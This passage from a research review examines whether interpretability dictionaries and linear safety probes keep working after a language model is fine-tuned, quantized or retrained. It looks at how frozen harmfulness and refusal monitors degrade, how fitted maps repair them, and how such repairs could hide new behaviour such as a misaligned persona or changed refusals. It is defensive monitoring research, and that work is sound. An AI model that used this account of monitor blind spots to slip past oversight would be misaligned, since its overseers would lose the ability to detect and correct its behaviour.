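which factors the matrix into a rotation, a stretch S and another rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the answer, R = UVᵀ. The inverse of R is its transpose, so one fit serves both directions and a round trip loses nothing. The constraint also prevents the map from arbitrarily rescaling directions that the data barely determine, which is why *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) adopts it. The drawback is that a rotation preserves every angle, so it cannot bring two features closer together or move them apart.

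*When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that a rotation can align two embedding models closely if the dot products between inputs are approximately the same in both. Researchers could therefore check in advance whether a rotation will be enough by comparing the two versions' dot products on a sample of tokens, leaving out tokens with very large activations, which would otherwise dominate the dot products.

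Finally, one can fit the identity plus a low-rank correction, P↓ = I + GH, where G has r columns and H has r rows. This suits a fine-tune that changes activations along a few directions. Chopra found one dominant direction of change at an early layer but not at a late one, so r would have to grow with depth. Nobody appears to have tried this map on a dictionary.

The table compares the number of fitted parameters for Gemma 3 1B, which has 1,152 dimensions, and Gemma 2 9B, which has 3,584. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) studied Gemma 2 9B with a 16,384-feature dictionary.

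| What is fitted | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Affine maps in both directions | 2.7 million | 25.7 million |
| Rotation and offset | 0.66 million | 6.4 million |
| Identity plus rank 16, and offset | 0.04 million | 0.12 million |
| Dictionary with 16,384 features | 37.8 million | 117.5 million |

The gap is much larger for dictionaries with many features per dimension. Chopra's widest dictionary for Gemma 3 1B has 262,144 features and about 604 million parameters, 227 times as many as the two affine maps.

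The small number of parameters also limits what a map can correct. In an n-dimensional stream, a linear map that leaves n independent directions unchanged is the identity, so it cannot turn any other direction. If fine-tuning changed a few hundred features and left the rest of a large dictionary alone, no linear map could follow the change exactly. Maps can correct changes that affect the whole stream consistently, but features that moved individually will stay wrong.

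### Which estimator works best

Rotation clearly beat linear regression in one comparison. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) related the activations of several models to the labeled features of a Gemma 2 2B dictionary, using each unit's peak activity on 500,000 passages. They tried to use texts about a known concept to find the neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to it. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always ranks first. Rotation scored 0.97 and linear regression 0.03, barely above chance.

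The size of this gap probably reflects the task. Puri and colleagues used the entries of each map to measure how similar a neuron was to a feature. In a regression, each entry also depends on all the other correlated features, so it can be tiny for a close match even when the map as a whole predicts well. The regression also did well with 10,000 passages and got much worse with more, which is odd because more data should help. How well a mapped dictionary works depends on how accurately the map predicts activations, which this test did not measure.

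Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared ridge maps with rotations on linear probes. They tested 27 cases, drawn from 25 model updates, and counted a failure when the corrected probe's false alarm rate was more than 1.5 times too high or too low. Ridge maps failed in all 27 cases and rotations in 13. However, they fitted these maps on about 1,000 harmless prompts, fewer than the models have dimensions. In a separate comparison with more than 4,000 prompts, some of them harmful, the rotation was better in only 2 of 7 cases with the probe they had tuned, but in 6 of 7 with a less regularized one. A rotation therefore looks safer when pairs are scarce, but this advantage may disappear with millions of tokens.

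### Moving dictionaries from small models to large ones

Chen and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of mapped dictionaries. They used three pairs of models from the same family and fitted the maps on up to 180,000 web documents, excluding special tokens. For each layer they chose in the smaller model, they picked the layer of the larger model whose activations had the closest linear relation to that layer's. This step is unnecessary between two checkpoints because their layers already correspond.

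To test the maps without a dictionary, they ran the first part of one model, mapped its activations, and let the other model finish the computation. The table shows the next-token loss:

| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

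For GPT-2, the larger model continued from the smaller one's activations almost exactly as well as the smaller model did. The maps were less accurate for the other two pairs.

They then moved the small models' dictionaries to the large models with the formula above:

| Models | FVU on small model | FVU after mapping to large | Rise in loss on small model | Rise in loss after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
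| Pythia | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The mapped dictionaries did better than random ones but much worse than a fully trained one. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to rank. GPT-2 small activations have 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium activations have 1,024, so the mapped dictionary can detect and write along at most 768 independent directions and misses anything outside their span.

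This limit does not apply between two checkpoints of the same width. Both maps are square, and if they are invertible, the mapped dictionary spans as many dimensions as the original.

A transfer between checkpoints could still fail, because the limit explains little of the rise in loss for GPT-2 and Pythia. Chen and colleagues also mapped the large model's activations down to the small model's space and back up, without a dictionary. This round trip passes through the same 768 dimensions, yet it raised GPT-2 medium's loss by only 0.04, compared with 0.96 for the mapped dictionary. For Pythia, the round trip added 0.15, compared with 2.16. Most of the rise in these two cases therefore came from using the dictionary to encode activations that resembled the small model's but did not come from it, so a good result for the map alone does not guarantee a good result for the dictionary. For Gemma,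 the round trip added 0.30 and the dictionary's original rise was 0.50, which together come close to the total of 0.85.

Least-squares maps also have a statistical limit, even when the two models have the same width. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a signal to the stream that is uncorrelated with the old model's activations. The map from new activations to old ones gives this signal zero weight, and the map back replaces it with its average. The mapped dictionary then cannot represent the signal, even if the frozen dictionary had features along its direction. A rotation avoids this because it discards no information.

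### What mapped features can still do

Even an inaccurate mapped dictionary is a good starting point for further training. On Pythia 160M, a dictionary that started from the mapped weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch. This comparison includes the computation for fitting the maps, which was about 1% of a full dictionary run, but not for training the small model's dictionary, which already existed. Feature directions also changed less during training when they started from the mapped weights.

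The savings may not hold for long training runs. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of reconstruction error against computation and found that error fell more slowly when training started from a mapped dictionary than from scratch, with exponents of 0.14 versus 0.16 for Pythia and 0.10 versus 0.15 for GPT-2. If these rough fits are correct, training from scratch would eventually catch up. Mapped dictionaries also passed on their dead features, which never fire.

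Single directions sometimes transferred without further training. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and applied them to Pythia 160M through the map. Probes that used the whole activation were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used a few dictionary features usually beat random features, but did poorly on programming languages and human languages until Chen and colleagues retrained them.

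One steering experiment computed a direction for each of 20 languages in Gemma 2 2B, moved it to Gemma 2 9B, and measured how often it made the larger model answer in that language. The transferred German direction worked in 83% of answers, compared with 85% for a direction computed in the larger model. The Greek one worked in 4%, compared with 87%. The French one worked in 69%, compared with only 9% for the larger model's own direction, so the comparison is noisy. Languages that are common in web text generally transferred better. This fits Dardenne's warning against extrapolating a correction, since a map fitted mainly on English text is fitted on very little Greek.

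Transfer was also weaker for directions meant to control the format of an answer, such as its length. Chen and colleagues computed these directions in instruction-tuned versions of both Gemma models, at the last token of the prompt, just after the chat template's markers. They suspect the map failed there because its training text contained no such markers. Leaving them out would matter even more when mapping between a base model and its chat version, because fine-tuning has changed how the model handles these tokens.

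Finally, they separated GPT-2's features into structural ones, which kept firing when another model rewrote a sentence, keeping its structure but changing its content, and semantic ones, which did not. They compared each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction in both models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. One feature that switches off an attention head in GPT-2 small did the same when mapped to GPT-2 medium, but also switched another head on.

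### A dictionary shared between model families

Kim and colleagues reused a dictionary on a model it had not been trained on. They built a common space of 3,072 dimensions and gave each model one linear adapter into the space and one out of it. The mapping also used two small nonlinear networks shared by all the models. They trained the adapters and networks on four models, then used the same models to train a dictionary of 32,768 features in the common space. To add OLMo 2 7B, they fitted only its pair of adapters.

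On the same text, about 24 of the dictionary's 32 active features on OLMo matched those on the four models it was trained on, as many as matched between any two of those four. Its FVU was 0.106 on OLMo, lower than the 0.132 to 0.145 on the four training models. But the loss rose by 0.398 on OLMo, more than on any of the four and about three times the 0.128 increase with a dictionary trained directly on OLMo.

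The FVU looks low because Kim and colleagues measured it in the common space, after the adapter had discarded part of the activation. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a round trip through the adapters lost 27% of their variance. For any mapped dictionary, the FVU should therefore be computed between ŷ and y in the new model's own coordinates. As with GPT-2, the maps alone did little damage. The round trip without the dictionary raised the loss by only 0.043.

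Fitting OLMo's adapters took few pairs. The share of texts that Kim and colleagues could match with another model rose from about 89% with 3,000 pairs to 99.6% with 10,000, and stayed there with 100,000. Matching is an easy test, so accurate reconstruction may need more pairs. Some models could not be connected at all, including Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which failed an initial check with fewer than 5% of texts matched.

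### Where the analogy with spectrometers fails

Checkpoints share a starting point, so a penalty that keeps the map close to the identity can replace the window that chemists use in piecewise standardization. That window has no counterpart here because the coordinates of a residual stream have no order.

Language models also have the advantage of more data. A chemist may have 30 transfer samples, whereas anyone with both models can produce millions of activation pairs by running them. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) used 500,000 tokens to fit affine maps between layers of a single model. Even so, a feature that fires once in a million tokens appears only about ten times in ten million pairs, too rarely to influence a least-squares fit. Tokens with very large activations influence the fit too much, because squaring the errors gives them enormous weight. Kim and colleagues reduce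 this problem by rescaling the activations before fitting, so that all directions have similar variance.

Chat text is difficult to use for fitting a map between a base model and its chat version, because the base model has rarely or never seen the markers of a chat template. Its activations on these tokens may be close to meaningless, in which case a map fitted to them would translate the chat model's activations into noise.

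There is also no laboratory value to check against, because nobody can measure the "strategic manipulation" in an activation as a chemist can measure the sugar in a juice. Workman and Mark's criterion of agreement between instruments doesn't help either, because the map was fitted to make the dictionary give similar codes on both models.

Generating new descriptions of the mapped features would be a more independent check. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) shows one way to do this with little compute. It uses small adapters to map decoder directions from dictionaries for 1B and 4B models into a 27B model trained to describe them. For the 4B dictionary, though, the 27B model's descriptions were no better than those from a 4B model trained for the same task.

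### When fine-tuning changes the content

The most serious difference is that two spectrometers measure the same juice, while fine-tuning can change both the instrument and the juice. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a model of representations that makes the distinction precise. With simplified symbols, an activation is

activation = A(z ⊙ m) + noise

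The vector z marks which attributes the text has, m gives each one's strength (⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry), and the columns of A are the directions that represent the attributes. In this model, z depends only on the text, while A and m depend on the network. An alignment map can undo a change in A if the same linear rule applies to every column. It should preserve a change in m, because an auditor wants to find amplified features, such as a misaligned persona. But least squares is fitted only to activations, so it corrects for both changes.

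Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes more than the coordinate system of the activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained new dictionaries on models before and after preference training, all with 64 active features. The dictionaries for the preference-trained models learned more slowly and ended with a higher reconstruction error. A pure rotation could not cause the higher error, since rotating the old dictionary would give the same error. However, larger activation norms could account for part of the increase, because the error was not divided by the variance.

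*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a similar problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. During fine-tuning, a penalty kept the model's image representations close to the original ones. The two sets of representations then scored a perfect 1.0 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation and overall scale, but the frozen dictionary's features overlapped by only 0.67. The penalty also discouraged rotation, so a map would have had little to correct. Small differences in content apparently changed many of the active features.

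An invented example shows why a map can hide such a change. Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the old dictionary has a feature for each, "medical question" for x₁ and "caution" for x₂. Fine-tuning turns every activation (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₂ + x₁). A simple medical question that used to produce the activation (1, 0) now produces (1, 1).

The frozen dictionary finds that the caution feature has started to fire. An auditor would conclude that the model has learned to be careful with medical questions. Least squares, by contrast, recovers the change exactly, so the downward map turns (1, 1) back into (1, 0). The mapped dictionary shows the same features as before, and the change moves to the decoder, where the medical feature now writes along (1, 1). The cosine between this direction and the old one is 0.71. A rotation gives a third answer, shown here for coordinates that vary independently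 and equally around zero:

| Dictionary | Medical question | Caution | Writing direction of "medical question" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Mapped by rotation | 1.34 | 0.45 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Mapped by least squares | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |

All three reconstruct (1, 1) perfectly, so neither FVU nor the spliced loss can distinguish them. Which one is correct depends on how the later layers use the activation. If they still read caution from the second coordinate, the model will add warnings to its medical answers and subtracting (0, 1) from the stream will remove them, so the frozen dictionary is correct. If fine-tuning also changed the later layers so that they read caution from the second coordinate minus the first, the model will behave as it did before and there will be no warnings to remove, so the least-squares dictionary is correct.

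Chopra assumes that any change in a frozen dictionary's codes reflects a genuine shift in the model. This is often reasonable for short fine-tunes, because training starts from the old weights and is unlikely to move the coordinates along with all the layers that read them, but the example shows how the assumption can fail. Trusting a mapped dictionary because it fits well is the opposite mistake, since with enough data the map can absorb much of what fine-tuning did. Chemists who use methods without shared samples can similarly mistake sweeter grapes for a fault in the instrument. Anyone who uses a mapped dictionary should also compare the old and new writing directions, and test the features whose directions changed most by removing or amplifying them.

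In real models too, a dictionary that reconstructs activations more accurately can be worse at preserving the model's behavior. Poduval and colleagues trained dictionaries on the part of each layer's activation that an affine map from an earlier layer could not predict. On Pythia 1.4B, these dictionaries explained 78% to 86% of the variance once mapped back, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary ones. Yet when Poduval and colleagues replaced the activations of four layers with reconstructions of the clean activations, the model predicted text better with the dictionaries that explained less variance.

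No published study appears to have tested mapping a dictionary between a model and its fine-tuned version. Chen and colleagues moved dictionaries between models of different sizes, and Kim and colleagues moved them between model families. Puri and colleagues aligned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to a Gemma dictionary, but not to each other. The experiment would take fairly little compute for Gemma 2 9B, since the Gemma Scope team has already trained dictionaries on both its base and instruction-tuned versions. Researchers would only need to fit the maps and compare the frozen, mapped and newly trained dictionaries on the same conversations at the same L0. They would then intervene on the features where the frozen and mapped versions disagree.

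## Repairing a frozen monitor with unlabelled activation pairs

The closest published test of calibration transfer on fine-tuned models uses linear probes rather than dictionaries. A linear probe gives an activation y the score w·y + b, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset. A high score means that the activation probably has the property the probe is meant to detect. Developers use probes as monitors, for instance to flag dangerous requests, and often leave them frozen when they update the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (June 2026), Evan Duan measured how often updates break these monitors, then repaired the broken ones with paired activations and no new labels.

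### Four monitors and twelve updates

Duan worked with the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and trained probes for four tasks:

- harmfulness: does the prompt ask for something harmful?
- personal data: does the text contain details that identify a person?
- refusal: is the request really unsafe, or does it only sound unsafe, like a question about killing a Python process?
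- high stakes: does an artificial prompt describe a situation with high or low stakes?

Each task had up to 1,000 examples. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at six layers from 4 to 24. Duan trained five probes per layer on different subsamples of the data.

Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods. The other seven used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Duan trained three adapters with LoRA, the usual kind, one to follow general instructions, one to refuse unsafe requests and one to rewrite text without personal data. Three more updates were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last, QLoRA, was a safety adapter on a quantized model. Duan completed 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells (combinations of model, task, update, layer and subsample) because three of the quantization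 methods were available only for Qwen.

The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Duan counted a drop of 0.05 or more as large.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
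| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the model's computation, so its small effect is unsurprising. The evidence on fine-tuning is limited because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight fine-tuned models. The two LoRA rows also add little independent evidence, since merging an adapter barely changes the computation and the rows have almost exactly the same failing cells. The comparison with QLoRA is uneven because Duan trained QLoRA only on safety data, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data.

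The damage depended on the task. Large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These figures include the nearly harmless quantization updates. Without those updates, the share must lie between 82% and 86% for personal data and between 8% and 12% for refusal. Duan suggests that personal data occupies directions with little variance, which fine-tuning can easily displace. Training the privacy adapter also directly changed how the models treat such text. But retraining a behaviour does not always break its monitor, since the refusal probes mostly survived the safety adapters.

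In most cases the updated activations still contained the information, but the frozen probe used the wrong direction. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan also tried to predict the damage before testing the updated model. The predictors, such as random forests, used the task, layer and type of update, the probe's original accuracy, and the geometry of the old activations, including the distance between the two classes. For comparison, Duan also used the average damage in similar cells as a prediction. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual damage, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect.

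| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One task | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |

A developer who had time to recheck only 30% of the cells would have found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by following the predictor than by using a simpler ranking.

The two largest gains may be inflated. When Duan left out a LoRA update, the merged version of that update stayed in the training data with nearly identical results, and the predictors were given the type of data each adapter was trained on. The test that left out a whole family has the same problem, because LoRA and merged LoRA count as separate families. Leaving out a model avoids this problem, but the gain there was only 0.03, below Duan's success threshold of 0.05.

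### The repair

For each model, update and layer, Duan ran both versions of the model on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a matrix A that maps each activation y from the updated model to the corresponding activation from the old one. None of these prompts appeared in the test data. The frozen probe then scores Ay instead of y. This is equivalent to replacing the probe's weight vector w with Aᵀw, just as a map between models folds into a dictionary's encoder. Duan does not name the method used to fit A, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge regression and a rotation.

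Duan planned to try more demanding repairs wherever the map failed, first recalibrating the scores, then training on a few new labels, and finally retraining the probe from scratch. None of these was necessary. Of the 216 cells chosen for the test, 105 needed no repair, and the map alone repaired the other 111. The repaired cells were 51 of the 54 for personal data, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and 9 for refusal.

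The criterion for success was lenient. A repair passed if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70, so a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and then rose to 0.71 would pass after recovering only a fifth of its loss. The reported averages are much better than the criterion requires. For personal data, the update had lowered the AUC by 0.13 to 0.15, and the repair brought it back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, slightly above their original 0.951. Duan describes the personal-data figures as the "best label-free AUC", which suggests that there were several versions of the repair. If the best one was chosen on the test data, the results look somewhat better than they are.

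Duan used two controls to check that the improvement came from the correspondence between the activations. The first replaced A with a random rotation. The second fitted A after shuffling the pairs, so that each new activation was paired with the old activation from a different prompt. Both made the probes much worse, but these controls are easy to beat. With shuffled pairs, for example, least squares can do little better than predict the average old activation every time, which would make any probe useless. The controls show that the pairing matters, but not how accurate the map is.

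The perfect record is unlikely to hold in general. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous submission from October 2026, *Fighting the Drift*, which applied frozen probes to two models as they underwent supervised, preference and reinforcement training. Alignment without labels closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but in some cases it fell short of the refitted probe or did worse than the frozen one.

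### Why other studies find less damage

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found almost no loss in probe performance after much heavier training. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the same base model on 800,000 samples. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

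These results are compatible because a probe can still separate the two classes after a rotation. After a 30° rotation, the old direction still captures cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between the classes. If the spread within each class along that direction does not grow, the AUC hardly falls. The distilled models kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than their rotations alone would predict.

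Tsatsos also used XSTest, the prompt set used for Duan's refusal monitor, which was the most robust of the four. But the choice of prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) used XSTest too and found that the AUC of ordinary probes fell by 0.048 to 0.098 after Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B had trained on only 256 or 512 examples of refusals.

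The choice of layer may explain more of the difference. Tsatsos selected the layer where the classes were easiest to separate, while Duan pooled results from six layers, and Bakker and Louizos averaged over the same six. At the layer Shire and Kim had selected before the update, the AUC changed by at most 0.006 in 18 tests on public models, but at other layers it fell by up to 0.106. A monitor at a good layer may therefore degrade much less than Duan's averages suggest.

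Bakker and Louizos also propose a method that doesn't require fitting a map. They describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts, using several layers at once, and train the probe on those angles. After the same refusal training, the AUC of these probes fell by 0.001 to 0.012 on the 7B model and by 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3B model. The method doesn't work with an existing dictionary, because the dictionary's features are directions in the stream, which the method replaces with a list of angles.

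Training that starts from a base model seems to move directions more than later stages do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions for awareness of being tested at several stages of training of the open OLMo models. The cosine similarity was at least 0.998 between the three post-trained versions, but only 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) between these and the base model.

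Steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, transfer less completely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and swapped them between related models. Base models given a vector from their instruction-tuned or mathematics version improved 28% to 74% as much as they did with their own vector.

### Properties of the prompt and states of the model

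All four of Duan's tasks classify the prompt. Even the refusal monitor predicts whether a request is unsafe, not whether the model will refuse it. Updating the model doesn't change facts about the prompt, such as whether it contains a home address, so the old labels remain correct. But many of the features that auditors care about describe the model, such as whether it is about to refuse, suspects a test or intends to deceive. Fine-tuning can change these features, which can make the old labels wrong.

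A map could then make the monitor report the old model's behaviour instead of the new model's, much as the least-squares map hid the new caution in the invented medical example. This argument is based on how the method works, and Duan's experiment does not test it. Suppose a probe detects when the old model is about to refuse, and the old model refuses 200 of 1,000 test prompts. After fine-tuning, the model refuses 50 of those and 100 others. A perfect map would turn each new activation into the old model's activation on the same prompt, so the repaired monitor would flag the same 200 prompts as before. It would raise 150 false alarms and miss 100 of the new model's 150 refusals.

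Real maps are imperfect, and they can recover the old reading only if the new activations still contain the necessary information. For refusal they probably do, since the old model's decision depended largely on the content of the prompt, which both versions represent. If the map is fitted on prompts where both versions behave alike, least squares has no change in behaviour to remove, so the map may correct the coordinates while leaving the new behaviour visible. But it must then extrapolate to the prompts where behaviour did change.

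Evidence from separate models partly supports this distinction. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) used 600 unlabelled sentences to fit rotations between six models from four families, then moved probes between the models. For several properties of the prompt, the simplest probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance accuracy of probes trained on the target model. They also tried to predict sycophancy, defined as the target model switching its answer to agree with the user. The AUC fell from 0.82 for probes trained on the target model to 0.62 for transferred ones, or from 0.78 to 0.71 with the simplest probes.

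A probe can fail here because the map misses the right direction or because the models behave differently on the same prompt. Alpman and Altun tried to separate the two causes. With the simplest probes, different behaviour accounted for 31% of the loss on all 300 prompts and 98% on a narrower set. On that set, the models' labels agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two versions of one model would usually agree more often, so different behaviour should cause less loss after a light fine-tune.

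Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found a similar split between base models and their post-trained versions. The direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed much the same and worked for interventions in both versions. A refusal direction taken from the post-trained model also worked in the base model, but one taken from the base model had only a limited effect in the post-trained model. One would expect this if the base model represents harmful content but does not reliably refuse it.

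Probes for a model's own behaviour can still transfer despite this distinction. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict which answer a model was about to choose in a multiple-choice test. When moved to a different model, these probes predicted that model's own choices with an average AUC of at least 0.983. One of the target models answered many questions wrongly, so a probe that only recognised correct answers would probably have failed on it. Their method compares activations with reference prompts rather than reproducing the old model's activation on each prompt, which may be why it can predict the new model's choices. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) also reports that probes trained on base models often predicted what an instruction-tuned model would answer when a jailbreak overcame its refusal, but did much worse for some subjects, such as political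 figures.

One way to keep labels valid is to attach them to fixed text that shows the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refits its probes on labelled pairs of prompts and answers as the model changes, because a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. However, reading someone else's deceptive answer may not put the model in the same state as producing one.

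A direct test would use a fine-tune that changes which requests the model refuses. Researchers could label each prompt by the new model's response and compare frozen, repaired and retrained probes only on prompts where the old and new models respond differently. If the repaired probe agreed with the old model on those prompts, the repair would have hidden the change in refusals.

### From one direction to a whole dictionary

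Each map in Duan's study served all four monitors, which is the study's most encouraging result for dictionaries. Duan fitted each map without using the probes or their labels, so it was not tailored to any of the four directions. Dictionary features along other directions might therefore benefit too.

Four directions are very few compared with the tens of thousands in a dictionary. The repair of a probe depends only on the vector Aᵀw, so errors in the map that leave this vector unchanged don't affect the probe. A large dictionary reads along so many directions that almost any error will affect some of its features. A better average fit doesn't guarantee better transfer either. Alpman and Altun found that more flexible maps predicted the activations more accurately than a rotation but transferred probes less well, because they shrank some directions much more than others.

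The AUC also does not depend on the alarm threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, or shrinks by 10%, the ranking of the examples stays the same and so does the AUC. But a feature activates only if its value crosses a threshold or is among the K largest. Shire and Kim set a single probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on Mistral 7B, then switched to the instruction-tuned version. The AUC fell by less than 0.006, but the probe now flagged 15% of harmless prompts. After another update, the share of harmful prompts that a probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUC.

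Rare features make this problem worse. Suppose a feature should fire on one token in 10,000 but, after mapping, also fires wrongly on one in 1,000. About ten of every eleven activations would then be wrong, although the AUC would fall by at most about 0.001. Duan's tests used roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples where possible. They also used only the last token of each prompt, while a dictionary has to work on every token.

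A dictionary must also write its reconstruction back into the stream. Duan's probes only read from it, and Alpman and Altun limited their study to reading after preliminary attempts to write rotated activations back into a model failed.

Resetting a probe's threshold solves much of the problem. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold, which brought the false alarm rate back to within 2% of its target in nine tests. The equivalent for a dictionary would be to reset each feature's threshold so that the feature fires as often as it did on the old model. This needs no labels, but if fine-tuning had made a misaligned persona more active on the text used to set the threshold, the new threshold would hide the increase.

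## Following features through a long sequence of checkpoints

Fitting a map or resetting thresholds can repair a dictionary after one update, but a model passes through many checkpoints during training. The activations may change only slightly from one checkpoint to the next, yet the total change can become too large for the old dictionary. The number of checkpoints a dictionary can cover therefore depends on how these small changes add up.

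### Five generations of training on a model's own text

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests how long a sparse dictionary remains usable in a self-consuming loop, where each generation of a model trains only on text from the previous one. Such loops narrow the range of what models write, an effect known as model collapse. They are an extreme case of what will happen as language models write a growing share of the text on the web and future models partly learn from it.

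The experiment ran for five generations on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. In each generation, the model produced about 5.1 million tokens without a prompt and then trained on them once. A control copy trained for the same number of steps on fresh text from the Pile. The control is necessary because any further training changes the activations, whatever the text.

By the fifth generation, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times its control's, compared with 1.46 times for Gemma. The Pythia control also got worse, with its perplexity rising from 23.2 to about 30, while the Gemma control improved.

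Gupte and colleagues trained the dictionaries on the original models. For Pythia, they trained them at layer 8 of 12, in three sizes from 4,096 to 65,536 features and in three architectures. For Gemma, they trained one with 16,384 features at each of layers 5, 12 and 19. They applied every dictionary unchanged to each generation, and also trained copies of the original dictionary further on each generation's activations. They report the results as damage, which is how much worse a dictionary does on the self-trained model than on the control from the same generation. They ran both models on the same web text, so a change of text cannot explain the damage.

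On Pythia, the frozen dictionaries reconstructed the activations less accurately with every generation and also became less sparse. The three architectures behaved similarly, and the largest dictionary degraded most. On Gemma, the degradation was slight at layer 5, moderate at layer 12, and large and growing at layer 19. Similarly, after Dream-7B was instruction-tuned, its base dictionary did clearly worse only at the deepest layer.

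Further training removed most of the damage to reconstruction in both models, even at Gemma's layer 19. Gupte and colleagues then used sparse probing to test whether individual features were still useful. For each of 35 classification tasks, such as recognising a profession, a language or a news topic, they picked the features whose average activity differed most between the classes. They trained probes on only the top one, two or five of these features, and another probe on all the features in the dictionary.

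In Pythia, probes with few features got worse from generation to generation, especially those with a single feature. Training the dictionary further did not fully fix this. Probes with all the features hardly changed, so the information was still in the code but no longer concentrated in a few features. A change of basis can cause this without affecting reconstruction. An auditor who uses one feature as an alarm would therefore lose accuracy, and the FVU would not show the loss.

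Gemma did not show the same lasting loss. Its few-feature probes got worse mainly at layer 12, and further training largely repaired them. One intervention test switches off the features for a misleading clue, such as gender, so that a profession classifier relies on it less. This worked less well on the self-trained versions of both models, and adapting the dictionary did not consistently help. Another tested whether switching off one class's features harms only that class's probe, and it showed no clear pattern. The evidence for a lasting loss of concentration therefore comes mainly from one layer of one small model.

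The design also leaves open how long a dictionary lasts in ordinary training. Damage is measured relative to the control, so any decay that also occurred in the control cancels out, and a dictionary that had become useless on both models would show no damage. Each sequence of models comes from a single training run. Gupte and colleagues suggest that a decayed dictionary may need adapting rather than replacing, but they did not train new dictionaries on the later generations. New dictionaries might have kept the information more concentrated.

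### The staleness penalty

To explain the decay, Gupte and colleagues analyse a simplified dictionary without sparsity. It reconstructs an activation by projecting it onto k directions, x̂ = Px, where P is the projection matrix. If the activations are centred and Σ is their covariance matrix, the average squared error is

mean of ‖x − Px‖² = tr[(I − P)Σ]

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The best projection keeps the k directions with the largest variance.

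Let P₀ be the best projection for the original model, and let Pₜ and Σₜ be the best projection and the covariance after t updates. On the new activations, the frozen dictionary has an error of tr[(I − P₀)Σₜ], and a fully adapted one has an error of tr[(I − Pₜ)Σₜ]. The difference is the staleness penalty:

Sₜ = tr[(Pₜ − P₀)Σₜ]

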